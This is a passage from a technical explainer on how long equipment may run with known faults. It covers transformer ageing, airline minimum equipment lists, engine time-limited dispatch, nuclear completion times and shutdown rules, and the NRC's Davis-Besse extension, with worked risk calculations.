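### A damage law and a measurement

To calculate any of these times, an engineer has to know how fast the damage grows under given conditions and what the conditions actually were. Even for transformers, which have a simple formula and decades of use behind them, both are uncertain.

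The formula comes mostly from tests on paper in sealed tubes with less than 0.5 percent moisture. According to a proposal in the 2005 minutes of IEEE's Transformers Committee, this misleads users because moisture and oxygen in working transformers speed up ageing. The proposed fix was to multiply F by a factor for each. If damp paper aged twice as fast, four hours at 130 °C would use 56 hours of insulation life instead of 28.

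The temperature is also hard to measure, because the hottest point is deep inside the winding. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, started a project to find a cheap and reliable way to estimate it from indirect measurements and thermal models. If the estimate is 130 °C and the true value is 135 °C, F is 11 instead of 7, and the four hours use 44 hours of life. If the paper were also damp, the loss would be 88 hours, more than three times what the owner had calculated.

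Someone also has to count the excursions. Little P.Eng. points out that the 1,000 variations in the piping code are the number the designer expects, and that the code, which covers the design of new piping, does not require anyone to count them in operation, so a pipe could exceed that number without its owner noticing.

Corrosion is easier to track because an inspector can measure the remaining pipe wall. If the pipe has lost 1 mm where the calculation predicted 0.5 mm, the owner can correct the running total and the assumed rate before allowing another excursion. Inspectors can't check the paper insulation inside a working transformer as directly, so an error in the formula or the temperature may accumulate for years.

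## Flying with a known fault: deferred repairs in aviation

Airlines regularly fly with known faults. Most of these faults are more like a reactor's broken pump than an overloaded transformer, since they add some risk to each flight until a mechanic repairs them. But an aircraft at the gate is already in a safe state, so the airline can avoid the risk by keeping it on the ground, whereas a reactor operator first has to shut the plant down and cool it.

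Under both US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rules, every piece of equipment that matters for airworthiness has to work at takeoff unless the airline's minimum equipment list (MEL) says otherwise. The FAA's guidance *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) treats the approved list as a change to the aircraft's design. If a broken item isn't on the list, or the airline ignores the conditions attached to it, the aircraft is not airworthy.

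Each aircraft type has a master list, which the manufacturer proposes and the regulator approves. Airlines base their own lists on it and may make them stricter but not more lenient. The lists leave out obvious necessities such as wings and landing gear. They also can't relax the limits in the flight manual, such as the aircraft's maximum speed, so the grace period applies only to equipment.

An item can be on the list because some flights don't need it. An aircraft that stays out of icing conditions can fly without its de-icing equipment, and one that flies only by day may not need a landing light. Other items are on the list because spare equipment or a different procedure does the same job.

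The letter M next to an item means that someone, usually a mechanic, has to carry out a maintenance procedure, such as locking an engine's start valve closed, before the aircraft flies with the fault. The letter O means that someone, usually the crew, has to follow an operating procedure. For example, if the satellite navigation fails, the crew or a dispatcher may have to plan a route along conventional airways. EASA expects mechanics to switch off a faulty item once, before the first flight with the fault, and crews to carry out or acknowledge their procedures before every flight.

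The time allowed before repair depends on what other equipment still works, as in these entries from EASA's *Certification Specifications and Guidance Material for Master Minimum Equipment List* (2025). The table gives only the main conditions.

| Fault on a commercial aeroplane | Main condition | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One autopilot out, another working | Switch off the faulty one | 10 days |
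| All autopilots out | Switch them off and allow for the crew's extra workload | 3 days |
| One of two long-range radios out | Satellite link to air traffic control works | 10 days |
| One of two long-range radios out | Alternative communication procedures only | 3 days |
| Both long-range radios out | Satellite voice link works through two independent providers | 2 flights |
| Cargo restraints missing | Leave the cargo compartment empty | 120 days |

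A helicopter whose radio altimeter fails may fly for at most 24 hours after someone finds the fault, and may spend no more than six of those hours over water. It also has to stay at least 500 feet above the water except when taking off or landing. The instrument measures height above the surface, so its loss matters most over water, where a pilot can easily misjudge height.

### Repair categories

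Both regulators sort the items into four categories. EASA revised parts of its guidance in 2025 but left the categories and their intervals unchanged.

| Category | Time to repair | Extension in the US | Extension in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stated for each item | From the regulator only | None |
| B | 3 days | Airline may extend once | Once, if the national authority permits it |
| C | 10 days | Airline may extend once | Once, if the national authority permits it |
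| D | 120 days | From the regulator only | Once, if the national authority permits it |

Category D is mainly for optional extras. According to EASA, an item qualifies only if its absence doesn't add to the crew's workload and neither their routine nor their training relies on it.

These are calendar days, and the day someone records the fault in the aircraft's log doesn't count. In an example from the FAA, a pilot records a category B fault at 10 a.m. on 26 January. The three days start on 27 January and end at midnight on 29 January, 86 hours after the entry. If the pilot had recorded the fault just after midnight that morning, the airline would have had almost four days. For category A items with a limit in flights or flight hours, the count starts when the airline formally defers the repair.

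A US airline that extends a category B or C interval has to tell the FAA within 24 hours, and the FAA can withdraw the privilege if the airline abuses it. The extension can be as long as the original interval, so the fault from 26 January could stay unrepaired until 1 February. Any further extension needs the FAA's approval. Because an extension can double the time an aircraft flies with a fault, EASA wants any risk calculation behind an interval to include the extension.

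The list applies until the pilot sets takeoff power. If something fails while the aircraft is taxiing, the airline has to repair the item or defer it under the list before takeoff, and the aircraft may have to return to the gate. If something fails after takeoff power is set, the crew follows the flight manual and its emergency procedures, and the airline has to deal with the fault before the next takeoff.

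The lists are weaker on combinations of faults. EASA forbids an airline to defer repairs to two items at once if one was allowed to be out of service because the other worked. For instance, an airline allowed to fly for ten days with one long-range radio broken because it has a working satellite link can't also defer a repair to that link. But EASA acknowledges in its model text for the master lists that they are unlikely to cover every combination, and it leaves the rest to the airline, which may keep flying if its staff judge the combination safe. A reactor operator, by contrast, has to begin shutting down if two pumps fail and no rule covers that case.

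That judgement depends on knowing what is broken. EASA expects an airline to identify a fault sufficiently before deferring it, because the visible fault may be a symptom of another one. This may have happened before the Spanair accident in Madrid in 2008. No one specially inspects the rest of the aircraft, because an item counts as working unless someone knows or has reported otherwise. Someone has to check an item only where the list uses the word "verified".

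### Allowing for the next failure

While one of a reactor's two diesel generators is out, the plant may be unable to cope with the loss of the other. An aircraft with a deferred repair must usually be able to cope with the next failure. Under EASA's rules, the manufacturer must consider the worst failure that could follow while the item is out. The combination must not be hazardous (roughly, a large loss of safety margin) or catastrophic (usually, the loss of the aircraft). The manufacturer must apply the same test to any outside event that the item protects against, such as ice. This helps explain why an aircraft can have ten days for a repair when a reactor may get only three.

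A fault known before departure can be less serious than the same fault arising mid-flight, because the crew can plan around it. But a fault that causes little trouble at the end of one flight may tire a crew that has to work around it on several flights, so EASA tells manufacturers not to rely on the severity they assigned when they certified the aircraft.

EASA can accept exceptions to the rule about the next failure if the manufacturer supports them with a calculation. It sets a target and a maximum for the probability of the dangerous outcome while the item is out:

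| Outcome | Target per flight hour | Maximum per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |

If the aircraft meets the target, the manufacturer doesn't have to calculate a time limit. A few items may fall between the target and the maximum, and for these the manufacturer has to calculate how long the aircraft may fly with the item out. At the maximum for a catastrophic outcome, the fleet may spend at most 1 percent of its operating time with the item out. Averaged over all flying, those hours contribute one catastrophe per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per flight hour).

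If such an item fails once in 10,000 flight hours, one percent of the fleet's flight time is about 100 hours per failure. An aircraft that flies up to 14 hours a day could fly those 100 hours in just over seven days. EASA wants the manufacturer to round down to a standard category, which here means three days. Even with a three-day extension and the day the fault is discovered, which does not count toward the limit, the aircraft would fly at most 98 hours before the repair.

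### Electronic engine controls

Engine makers do a similar calculation for the computers that control thrust. Prescott and Andrews, who study the reliability of these systems, trace the practice to the 1980s, when electronic controls replaced hydromechanical ones on commercial aircraft. Pilots no longer had a hydromechanical backup if the electronics failed, so the electronics needed their own redundancy, typically two channels that can each run the engine.

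With two channels, a single fault usually leaves the engine running normally but with less backup, so the case for allowing repair time is the same as for a reactor's two diesel generators. SAE's engineering standard *Guidelines for Time-Limited-Dispatch (TLD) Analysis for Electronic Engine Control Systems* (ARP5107C, 2018) gives methods for calculating how long an engine may operate with faults in redundant parts. The FAA's *Policy for Time Limited Dispatch (TLD) of Engines* (2001) announced a clarified version of a 1993 policy, and EASA's 2025 guidance still refers to the policy.

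The event to avoid is a loss of thrust control, in which the pilot can no longer properly control an engine's power. Engineers first calculate how often this would happen if the engine always ran with a particular fault. *Time-Limited Dispatch*, a research summary from the University of Nottingham, gives the thresholds:

| Loss of thrust control with the fault present, per million flight hours | Dispatch category |
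|---|---|
| Up to 75 | Long time |
| 75 to 100 | Short time |
| Above 100 | No dispatch |

A fourth category covers faults that don't affect this rate at all, and the manufacturer or airline can set the time for those.

The engine analysis classifies pairs of faults separately from single faults, so it deals with combinations much more systematically than the minimum equipment list does. In the Nottingham summary's example system, each of the five single faults allows long-time dispatch. Of the eight pairs, two also allow long-time dispatch, four allow only short-time dispatch and two ground the aircraft.

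EASA also says that an engine should not be dispatched after the complete loss of a critical function, just as a reactor operator can't use a RICT after a loss of function.

The second cap applies to the average over the whole fleet, including hours flown without faults. Turbine engines may lose thrust control at most 10 times per million flight hours on average, which is about the rate for engines with the old hydromechanical controls. The new electronic controls therefore had to be as reliable as the old ones, even with airlines deferring some repairs.

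### Calculating the time

Suppose an engine loses thrust control 5 times per million hours with no fault and 60 times with one. The fault arises after 5,000 fault-free hours on average, and the airline always carries it for the full allowed time T. Each cycle then consists of 5,000 hours at the lower rate and T hours at the higher one, so the average rate per million hours is

(5 × 5,000 + 60T) ÷ (5,000 + T)

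Setting this to 10 gives

25,000 + 60T = 50,000 + 10T

50T = 25,000

T = 500 hours

The fault is in the long-time category because 60 is below 75, and the airline can take up to 500 hours to repair it without the average exceeding the cap. The average would be 6.1 if the airline always finished within 100 hours, and 14.2, well above the cap, if it took 1,000. EASA therefore puts intervals from this kind of analysis in category A and allows no extension.

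The nuclear ICCDP measures the risk of one outage, but this average also depends on how often outages happen. If the fault arose every 2,500 hours instead of every 5,000, T would fall to 250 hours.

However, a limit on the average can permit a very dangerous state if that state is rare. Suppose another fault arises only once in a million hours but raises the rate to 10,000 per million, or one loss of thrust control every 100 hours. The limit on the average would still allow about 500 hours with this fault, during which the engine would be expected to lose thrust control five times. The fleet average would barely change because so few aircraft ever have the fault, but passengers on those aircraft would face 2,000 times the normal rate. Under the cap of 100 per million hours, the aircraft would be grounded. The cap works like the RICT scheme's ceiling on core damage frequency.

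The cap on a single fault isn't enough by itself either, because the original fault, at 60 per million, would stay within it however long the repair was deferred. If airlines left that fault unrepaired for 5,000 hours each time, the engines would have it half the time, and the average would rise to 32.5 per million.

At the permitted maximum of 100 failures per million hours, one engine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing thrust control on a ten-hour flight. An airliner can fly on its other engine, and if that engine has no fault and fails independently, the chance that both lose thrust control is about 1 in 20 million. But both engines normally run the same software, so a common-cause failure could make the true chance much higher.

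### Sharing the average between faults

Real engines have many possible faults, and all of them share the same average. In the example, 500 hours for the first fault uses up the whole allowance, leaving nothing for a second one. Suppose the second fault arises once in 10,000 fault-free hours and raises the rate to 90 per million, which puts it in the short-time category. If the airline never has both faults at once, the two times must satisfy

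100T₁ + 80T₂ ≤ 50,000

Cutting the first time from 500 to 400 hours leaves 125 hours for the second. The manufacturer can choose a different split, such as 300 and 250 hours. Giving more time to faults that take longer to repair would make sense, as long as no fault exceeds its own cap.

Manufacturers also use standard intervals. One commenter on a draft of EASA's guidance noted that it set the short-time interval for newly introduced systems at 125 flight hours, and objected that more recent certifications had justified longer times. According to the same commenter, the FAA's original policy was that a system needed 250,000 hours of experience to reach maturity.

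That much flying would test some parts of the calculation far better than others. With a 500-hour limit, the engines in the first example would develop the fault about 45 times in 250,000 hours, enough to check roughly how often it arises. But they would lose thrust control only once or twice while the fault was present. If the true rate in that state were 120 per million instead of 60, the expected number would be between two and three, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance. At that higher rate, the fault would belong in the no-dispatch category, yet airlines could fly with it for 500 hours at a time without the flight record clearly showing the mistake. The manufacturer therefore has to rely on failure data for individual components and a model of how they work together.

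## What must be done meanwhile, and what happens when time runs out

An aircraft with a deferred repair often flies under special procedures, such as a route that avoids icing. Nuclear and chemical plants also take compensatory measures, which are extra precautions used while a requirement is not met. If the crew can't finish the repair in time, the operator has to bring the plant to a safe state, and the transition carries its own risk.

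### Compensatory measures

The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2019), part of its enforcement manual, gives three ways a compensatory measure can reduce risk:

- it makes a triggering event less likely;
- it makes the redundant equipment less likely to be unavailable;
- it makes operators more likely to respond correctly.

While a diesel generator is broken, the owner can postpone work in the switchyard, where a mistake could cut the plant off from the grid. The crew can protect the other generator by inspecting it and keeping all maintenance work away from it. Supervisors can brief the shift on what to do if the grid fails. The Technical Specifications Task Force's *Use of Maintenance Rule Risk Assessments in TSTF-585* (2022) gives similar examples and also lists portable backup equipment and plans for a quick repair.

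More frequent checks can partly replace a lost instrument. If all the coolant leak monitors fail, the crew can calculate whether any water is missing and take air samples inside the containment. Reducing power can also help, because the fuel then produces less heat after a shutdown and the crew has more time to restore cooling. An industry proposal in the NRC's files suggests measures as simple as fans, open doors and ice vests for a control room that has lost its cooling.

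In a risk calculation, each measure changes one of the numbers in an accident sequence. In the earlier example, a plant with one generator out loses all power once in 500 years. If stopping switchyard work prevents a fifth of grid failures, the plant loses all power once in 625 years. Suppose the owner also brings in a portable generator. The generator fails in 5 percent of cases and the crew fails to connect it in time in 10 percent, so this backup fails in about 14.5 percent of cases. With both measures, the plant would lose all power about once in 4,300 years.

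Most of that improvement depends on the crew. If a storm has brought down the grid and the crew has to work in the dark, the crew might fail half the time, and the figure drops to once in about 1,200 years. Engineers can estimate how often a generator fails from many tests, but they may have only a few drills to show how often a crew fails under such conditions. Procedures can also lapse without anyone noticing, for instance when a new shift doesn't know to stay out of the switchyard. In its guidance on risk-informed changes, the NRC therefore warns against relying too heavily on procedures to compensate for design weaknesses.

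If the crew still doesn't know whether a fault has a common cause, the RICT rules let the owner take extra precautions instead of recalculating the risk. The NRC accepts only precautions that the calculation has not already credited, which prevents the owner from counting the same measure twice. For example, if the portable generator has already been used to justify a longer completion time, it can't also count as a precaution against a common-cause failure.

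### Bypassing a safety function in a process plant

Chemical plants and refineries use automatic safety functions, each made up of sensors, a logic unit and usually a valve. Such a function might stop the feed to a vessel when the pressure gets too high. To test or repair a sensor without stopping the plant, technicians may bypass the function, so that it no longer acts.

The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61511 covers such systems. It allows operation with a device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has shown that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. The owner has to define how long a bypass may last. The standard calls the longest time allowed to repair a fault after detection the "maximum permitted repair time". It sets no general number of hours, so each site has to justify its own limit. If the measures can't keep the process safe,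 the operator has to bring it to a safe state.

Suppose the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once in ten years and the safety function fails one time in 100. The vessel then has an accident once in 1,000 years. During a bypass, every dangerous rise leads to an accident, so three days in bypass carry as much risk as 300 ordinary days.

The owner could station an operator to watch an independent pressure gauge and close a valve by hand. Risk analysts commonly assume that a person in this role fails about one time in ten. The three days would then carry the risk of 30 ordinary days, still ten times the normal rate. To replace the function fully, the owner needs another measure that cuts the risk tenfold and doesn't depend on the same operator. Postponing the operations that usually cause the pressure to rise might be enough.

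If a compensating measure depends on an operator responding to an alarm, IEC 61511 treats the alarm as part of the safety system, so the owner can't rely on an ordinary alarm that might fail along with the equipment it is meant to replace.

Fixed nuclear completion times often limit only how long a plant may operate outside its limits, whereas IEC 61511 also requires the owner to keep the hazard rate down. The IEC requirement is stricter, but its result depends more on the quality of the temporary measures.

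### The default shutdown

When an operator misses a completion time, the licence usually says which state the plant must reach next. If it doesn't, a general rule called LCO 3.0.3 applies. The same rule applies when no condition in the licence covers the fault, or when the licence refers the operator to it directly. Mann (2021), in *Draft Traveler for NRC Feedback*, a proposal by the Technical Specifications Task Force to change the rule, gives the deadlines then in the model licences:

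| Time since the rule began to apply | Pressurised-water reactor | Boiling-water reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Begin shutting down | Begin shutting down |
| 7 hours | Hot standby | Startup mode, at very low power |
| 13 hours | Hot shutdown | Hot shutdown |
| 37 hours | Cold shutdown | Cold shutdown |

In a pressurised-water reactor, hot shutdown means the coolant is between 200 and 350 °F. The second deadline for boiling-water reactors is now optional, because the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation of Technical Specifications Task Force Traveler TSTF-597, Revision 0* (2024) approved a change that removes it. Two failed accumulators trigger this rule, which explains the seven hours in Lochbaum's example.

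The first hour is for preparation. The original 1975 rule required pressurised-water reactors to reach hot standby within one hour. In 1980 the NRC changed this to one hour of preparation and six hours to reach hot standby, in the same letter that described the 72 hours for a diesel generator. According to the Technical Specifications Task Force, guidance from 1987 explained that the operator needs the hour to agree with the grid dispatcher on the loss of generation.

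The later stages give the plant time to cool. If the coolant temperature drops too fast, the inside of the reactor vessel shrinks before the outside, which stresses the metal. A typical limit on the cooling rate is 100 °F an hour. Cooling from about 550 to 200 °F at that rate would take three and a half hours, but the rule allows 30 hours between hot standby and cold shutdown, so a crew with only the minimum required equipment can cool the plant without rushing.

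Stopping the chain reaction first also ends most of the heat production early. Immediately after a shutdown, the fuel still produces about 6 percent of full power, but a day later it produces only about half a percent. Most accidents therefore become easier to handle well before the plant is cold.

Mann argued that one hour is too short to prepare for a shutdown. US plants had 52 immediate shutdowns required by their technical specifications in roughly 1,000 reactor-years, about one per reactor every 19 years. Crews practise these shutdowns on simulators but rarely perform one at a real plant, and people make more mistakes under time pressure. About half of the shutdowns that crews began under LCO 3.0.3 were never completed. Mann took this as evidence that more time would often avoid a shutdown. It also shows that the existing rule allows time for quick repairs, since a crew may stop the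 shutdown once the equipment works again.

The proposal would allow 24 hours before the shutdown must begin, if the owner didn't plan the outage and has assessed and managed the risk. The Technical Specifications Task Force set the limit on extra core damage probability at 10⁻⁶. Under that limit, a 24-hour outage could raise the core damage frequency by at most about 3.7×10⁻⁴ a year. At one example plant, operators can calculate the risk of a new combination of faults in one or two minutes.

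Mann supported the longer delay partly by pointing out that most of the systems concerned are on standby, so the reactor runs normally without them. This argument is weak because it applies equally to standby systems whose loss is very dangerous. The limit on calculated risk is a better argument, but the proposal would apply that limit even when a safety function is missing entirely, which the RICT scheme does not allow. Mann kept the immediate shutdown for one such case, a failure of the plant's electrical distribution that leaves too little equipment to keep the reactor safely shut down.

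The NRC had sent three sets of comments on the drafts by March 2022, and the task force was still presenting the idea as a proposal that October. For certain systems, the NRC has accepted separate completion times to avoid the risk of an immediate shutdown. These times are 24 hours, except for the pressuriser's relief valves, which have eight hours.

### When stopping is riskier

The NRC considers full power and cold shutdown the two safest conditions for a reactor, and says that moving between them can add risk. During a shutdown, the crew changes how the plant removes heat and starts equipment that may have been idle for months. A mistake or a failed pump matters more during these changes than in steady operation.

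The broken equipment may be needed for the shutdown. Mann gives the example of low-pressure emergency pumps that also cool the fuel once the reactor is cold. If they fail, the reactor can still run, but it will need them after it is shut down. In another example, both diesel generators and one of two grid connections are out. Shutting down would also remove the plant's main generator as a source of power.

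The operator can compare the two options. Let h be the extra hazard rate from running with the fault and t the time still needed for the repair. Let D be the risk of shutting down and later starting up again, and s the hazard rate while the plant is shut down with the fault. If the repair takes equally long in both states, continuing is safer when

h·t < D + s·t

This is the same comparison as in the Swedish method, with the risk of the transition separated from the risk during the repair. The left side leaves out the plant's normal risk, which the licence accepts whenever the plant runs. If h is greater than s, continuing is safer as long as

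t < D ÷ (h − s)

If s is equal to h or greater, continuing is always safer, however long the repair takes.

Suppose the train from the earlier example also cools the reactor after a shutdown. At power, its outage adds 2.2×10⁻⁷ a day to the risk. In hot shutdown the steam generators can still remove the heat, so the hazard rate is only 5×10⁻⁸ a day, but going down and returning to power adds 8×10⁻⁷. Cold shutdown depends on the other train, so the hazard rate there is 3×10⁻⁷ a day, and the longer transition adds 1.2×10⁻⁶. These figures are illustrative.

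| Where the crew makes the repair | Total risk, 3-day repair | Total risk, 10-day repair |
|---|---|---|
| At power | 0.7×10⁻⁶ | 2.2×10⁻⁶ |
| Hot shutdown | 1.0×10⁻⁶ | 1.3×10⁻⁶ |
| Cold shutdown | 2.1×10⁻⁶ | 4.2×10⁻⁶ |

Staying at power is safest for repairs shorter than about 4.7 days, and hot shutdown is safest for longer ones. Cold shutdown is always the worst choice here, although it sounds the most cautious. A similar comparison applies to an automated car that must either stop in its lane or drive on to the next exit.

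Here t is the repair time still needed, so it doesn't matter how long the equipment has already been broken. If the seven-day completion time is about to end and the crew needs 12 more hours, continuing to operate adds a risk of about 1.1×10⁻⁷, while even hot shutdown adds at least 8×10⁻⁷. On these figures, the operator should finish the repair without shutting down.

But crews often underestimate how long a repair will take. A crew that says "one more day" every day for three weeks could justify each extra day with this formula, and the plant would accumulate a risk of 4.6×10⁻⁶. A fixed deadline prevents this but sometimes forces a shutdown just before the repair is done. The formula also applies only if the crew can make the repair while the plant is running. If the broken part is in a hot or radioactive area, shutting down may be the only option.

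### Hot instead of cold shutdown

Many licences used to require cold shutdown whenever the operator missed a completion time. A cold reactor makes too little steam to carry its heat away, so it depends on electric pumps and a separate cooling system. In April 2000 the owners of Combustion Engineering plants proposed hot shutdown as the final state for many LCOs. The Technical Specifications Task Force's *Transmittal of Revised Risk-Informed End State Travelers* (2009) explains that they proposed this because past events had shown that the risk of core damage while entering and using shutdown cooling was not negligible.

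The owners used both risk calculations and traditional safety analysis to compare the states. They concluded that the new final states were at least as safe as the old ones, and the NRC approved their report in July 2001. The resulting licence text covered 26 specifications, including those for emergency power, containment spray and cooling water. An owner who uses it must still assess the risk of staying in hot shutdown with the equipment broken.

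Other reactor types followed. The Nuclear Energy Institute submitted the analysis for Westinghouse plants in September 2005, and the NRC's *Draft Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* reviewed it. The Technical Specifications Task Force sent the matching licence text in December 2009.

In December 2002 the NRC asked whether the new rule could apply after a complete loss of function. The task force found two such cases that the NRC's evaluation had not covered, one of which involved the logic that starts the emergency systems in some plants. It restored the requirement for cold shutdown in both cases. This was sensible, because a hot plant still holds a lot of energy and may need the missing function if a pipe breaks.

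The second problem involved startups. Operators usually had to assess the risk before starting up with broken equipment, but this requirement no longer applied once hot shutdown became the final state, because a plant could stay there indefinitely with the fault. An operator could then have heated a cold plant to hot shutdown without a risk assessment, although the analysis had only justified stopping there while shutting down. In July 2009 the NRC asked for a correction, and the task force added a note to each affected action, requiring a risk assessment first.

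The task force's form for the change listed the benefit as "Shortens Outages". A plant that doesn't have to cool down fully can return to power sooner, so the owners also gained financially.

### When the regulator allows more time

If a crew is close to finishing a repair when the completion time ends, the owner can ask the NRC for enforcement discretion. If the NRC agrees, the plant will still violate its licence, but the NRC will not enforce the requirement for a stated period. The plant may never operate beyond a safety limit.

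The NRC prefers to change the licence, which it can do quickly in an emergency. It considers enforcement discretion only if there is too little time for that and the owner could not reasonably have avoided the situation. It excludes planned maintenance and violations that have already happened. The owner must explain:

- what caused the fault and whether other equipment has it too;
- how the crew will finish the repair in the time requested;
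- which compensatory measures will reduce the risk, and how.

The completion time keeps running while the NRC decides, so an owner who hasn't made a convincing case before it expires has to begin the required shutdown. NRC staff assess the risk themselves and check the owner's claims where they can, for example by inspecting the plant. The head of the NRC's regional office or a delegate decides, with agreement from headquarters, and may end the permission early. The owner may apply orally but must send a written request within two working days.

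The NRC requires "no net increase" in radiological risk, but defines this to allow a small increase. As a guide, the added probability of core damage should be at most 5×10⁻⁷, and the added probability of a large early release at most 5×10⁻⁸. The core damage figure is a twentieth of the limit for a risk-informed completion time (RICT).

In the earlier example, the broken train adds 8×10⁻⁵ a year to the core damage frequency, so the added probability of core damage reaches 5×10⁻⁷ after about 2.3 days. To get five days, the owner would need compensatory measures that cut the increase in frequency by more than half. The NRC says that periods longer than five days should be rare. It expects owners with a RICT programme to need enforcement discretion only in exceptional cases, since a longer completion time usually leaves them time to apply for a licence change.

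The NRC's *Information Collection* (2023) estimated that four owners a year would request enforcement discretion, which is about one request every 23 years for each of the country's more than 90 reactors. The estimate doesn't show how many requests the NRC would grant. The document also put the reporting work at 600 hours a year, or 150 hours per request, so an owner who has only the one hour that LCO 3.0.3 allows for preparation has little chance of getting permission before the shutdown begins.

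## How time allowances have failed

Anyone who sets a grace period has to assume what is wrong with the equipment, how quickly it can get worse and what else still works. The NRC gave the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio extra time for suspected cracks while a more dangerous kind of damage went unnoticed. Before the Spanair accident in Madrid, the airline deferred the repair of a fault that may have been a symptom of another one.

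### Davis-Besse: the extension

The lid of the Davis-Besse reactor, called the vessel head, is made of steel about six inches thick. Sixty-nine metal tubes, called nozzles, pass through it and hold the mechanisms that move the control rods. Between November 2000 and April 2001, operators of four other reactors found cracks in such nozzles. If a crack ran all the way around a nozzle, the pressure inside the reactor could force the nozzle out, and coolant would escape through the hole.

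In August 2001 the NRC asked the owners of the 12 most susceptible reactors to inspect the nozzles by 31 December or explain why waiting was safe. The inspection required a shutdown. Ten of the reactors met the date. The owner of an eleventh, D.C. Cook Unit 2, got 19 more days because that reactor had already been shut down for part of the year. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002.

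All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles, so Davis-Besse probably had them too. Its licence allowed no leak through the pressure boundary. This was an operating requirement rather than a safety limit, but it allowed no time for repairs, and an operator who found a leak had to shut down within 36 hours. Nobody had seen a leak, but it was impossible to look for one properly while the reactor was running.

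In November the NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down by 31 December. According to *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2002), a report by the NRC's Inspector General, a senior NRC manager then asked FirstEnergy what it could do to persuade the agency not to issue the order. Besides promising a full inspection, the company offered to:

- shut down by 16 February instead of 30 March;
- lower the temperature of the coolant leaving the reactor from 605 to 598 °F, which would slow the cracking;
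- postpone maintenance and tests so that more of the backup safety equipment stayed available;
- train operators further and dedicate staff to responding to an accident.

The NRC staff voted twice on the offer. They first voted on whether to accept it or issue the order, and three people wanted the order. They then voted only on whether a nozzle failure or other serious event was likely before 16 February. Everyone agreed it was unlikely, and the NRC let the reactor run.

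### The risk estimate

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and is now called the Government Accountability Office, examined the decision in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). The NRC had estimated that a nozzle would fail and cause a loss of coolant about once in 50 years. FirstEnergy had estimated that such an accident would damage the core about one time in 370. Together these give

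0.02 × 0.0027 = 5.4×10⁻⁵ a year

The suspected cracks roughly doubled the plant's normal core damage frequency, which was between 4×10⁻⁵ and 6.6×10⁻⁵ a year. Over the 47 days from 31 December to 16 February, the extra probability of core damage was about 7×10⁻⁶. The NRC gave FirstEnergy a slightly lower figure of 5×10⁻⁶, or 1 in 200,000, although officials later disputed having used that number.

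GAO noted that 5×10⁻⁶ was ten times the level the NRC's guidance suggested for relaxing a licence requirement. NRC officials answered that the situation was temporary and that the agency had accepted much higher risks at other plants. Either figure would fit within the 10⁻⁵ budget that owners now use for risk-informed completion times, so the estimate's main weakness was probably not its size.

The uncertainty was a bigger problem. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, quoted a staff briefing from 30 November 2001 that put the added core damage frequency between 1.1×10⁻⁶ and 1.3×10⁻⁴ a year, before any compensatory measures. Over 47 days, that is an added core damage probability of between 1.4×10⁻⁷ and 1.7×10⁻⁵. The lower figure would meet the guidance GAO cited, but the upper one would exceed even the 10⁻⁵ budget. GAO's consultants thought a proper uncertainty analysis would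 have left the estimate's value questionable.

The compensatory measures didn't clearly reduce the risk either. One NRC official called them "window dressing", because a slightly lower temperature for seven weeks would hardly slow a crack. The staff did think it important to have an operator ready to start safety equipment by hand. But the NRC learned only after accepting the offer that this operator would also have regular duties, a misunderstanding the two sides later settled.

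### What the inspection found

FirstEnergy found 24 cracks in five nozzles. Nine ran lengthwise and went through the wall, so coolant could leak out. Only one crack ran around a nozzle, and it was short and shallow. In this respect the plant was in better condition than the NRC staff had conservatively estimated.

Next to one nozzle, however, the inspectors found a cavity about five inches long and four to five inches wide. Boric acid from the leaking coolant had eaten through the full six inches of carbon steel. Only the stainless steel lining, less than half an inch thick, still held back the coolant. It was not designed to withstand the coolant's pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. In a preliminary analysis, the NRC estimated that the head would have lasted another two to 13 months after 16 February. FirstEnergy had originally wanted to shut down the reactor six weeks after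 that date.

The NRC's calculation wrongly assumed that a nozzle breaking off was the only serious danger, and it left out corrosion of the head. According to GAO's consultants, the staff apparently thought that leaking coolant would flash into steam and leave harmless dry crystals. But boric acid can stay moist beneath a dry crust and become more concentrated, which makes it more corrosive. An industry study in the late 1980s had found that corrosion under such conditions could reach four inches a year, fast enough to get through six inches of steel in 18 months.

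FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute. The licence allowed up to one gallon a minute from unidentified sources, forty times as much, so an operator could stay within the limit while the leak destroyed part of the head.

An NRC inspection team concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years, which would mean the reactor was already in a dangerous state when the extension began. In 2007 the NRC learned of another analysis, which FirstEnergy had commissioned for an insurance dispute. It concluded that the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks, in which case much of it could have formed during the extension. FirstEnergy had a financial interest in the dispute, so this conclusion needs some caution.

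### Was the decision wrong?

The Inspector General found that the NRC had allowed the extension largely because it wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC also seemed to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant, although the law requires only that it lack reasonable assurance that the plant is safe. The staff had not fully understood the compensatory measures or recorded their analysis, and the NRC did not explain its reasons in writing until a year later.

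The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected most of this on behalf of the Commission in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003). He said the staff had allowed the extension only after agreeing unanimously that the cracks posed no significant safety concern over such a short time. The inspection had confirmed their predictions about the cracks. He accepted that the staff should have documented the decision earlier, but called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge them by corrosion they hadn't known about.

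The staff could have included corrosion as a possibility without knowing about the cavity. The NRC had known since at least 1979 that boric acid could corrode reactor parts, and it knew of the problems at French plants. The point about hindsight is still fair, and even GAO did not necessarily question the decision itself. The staff's predictions about the cracks were confirmed, which shows that they understood the cracks, but the cavity formed by a process they had not modelled.

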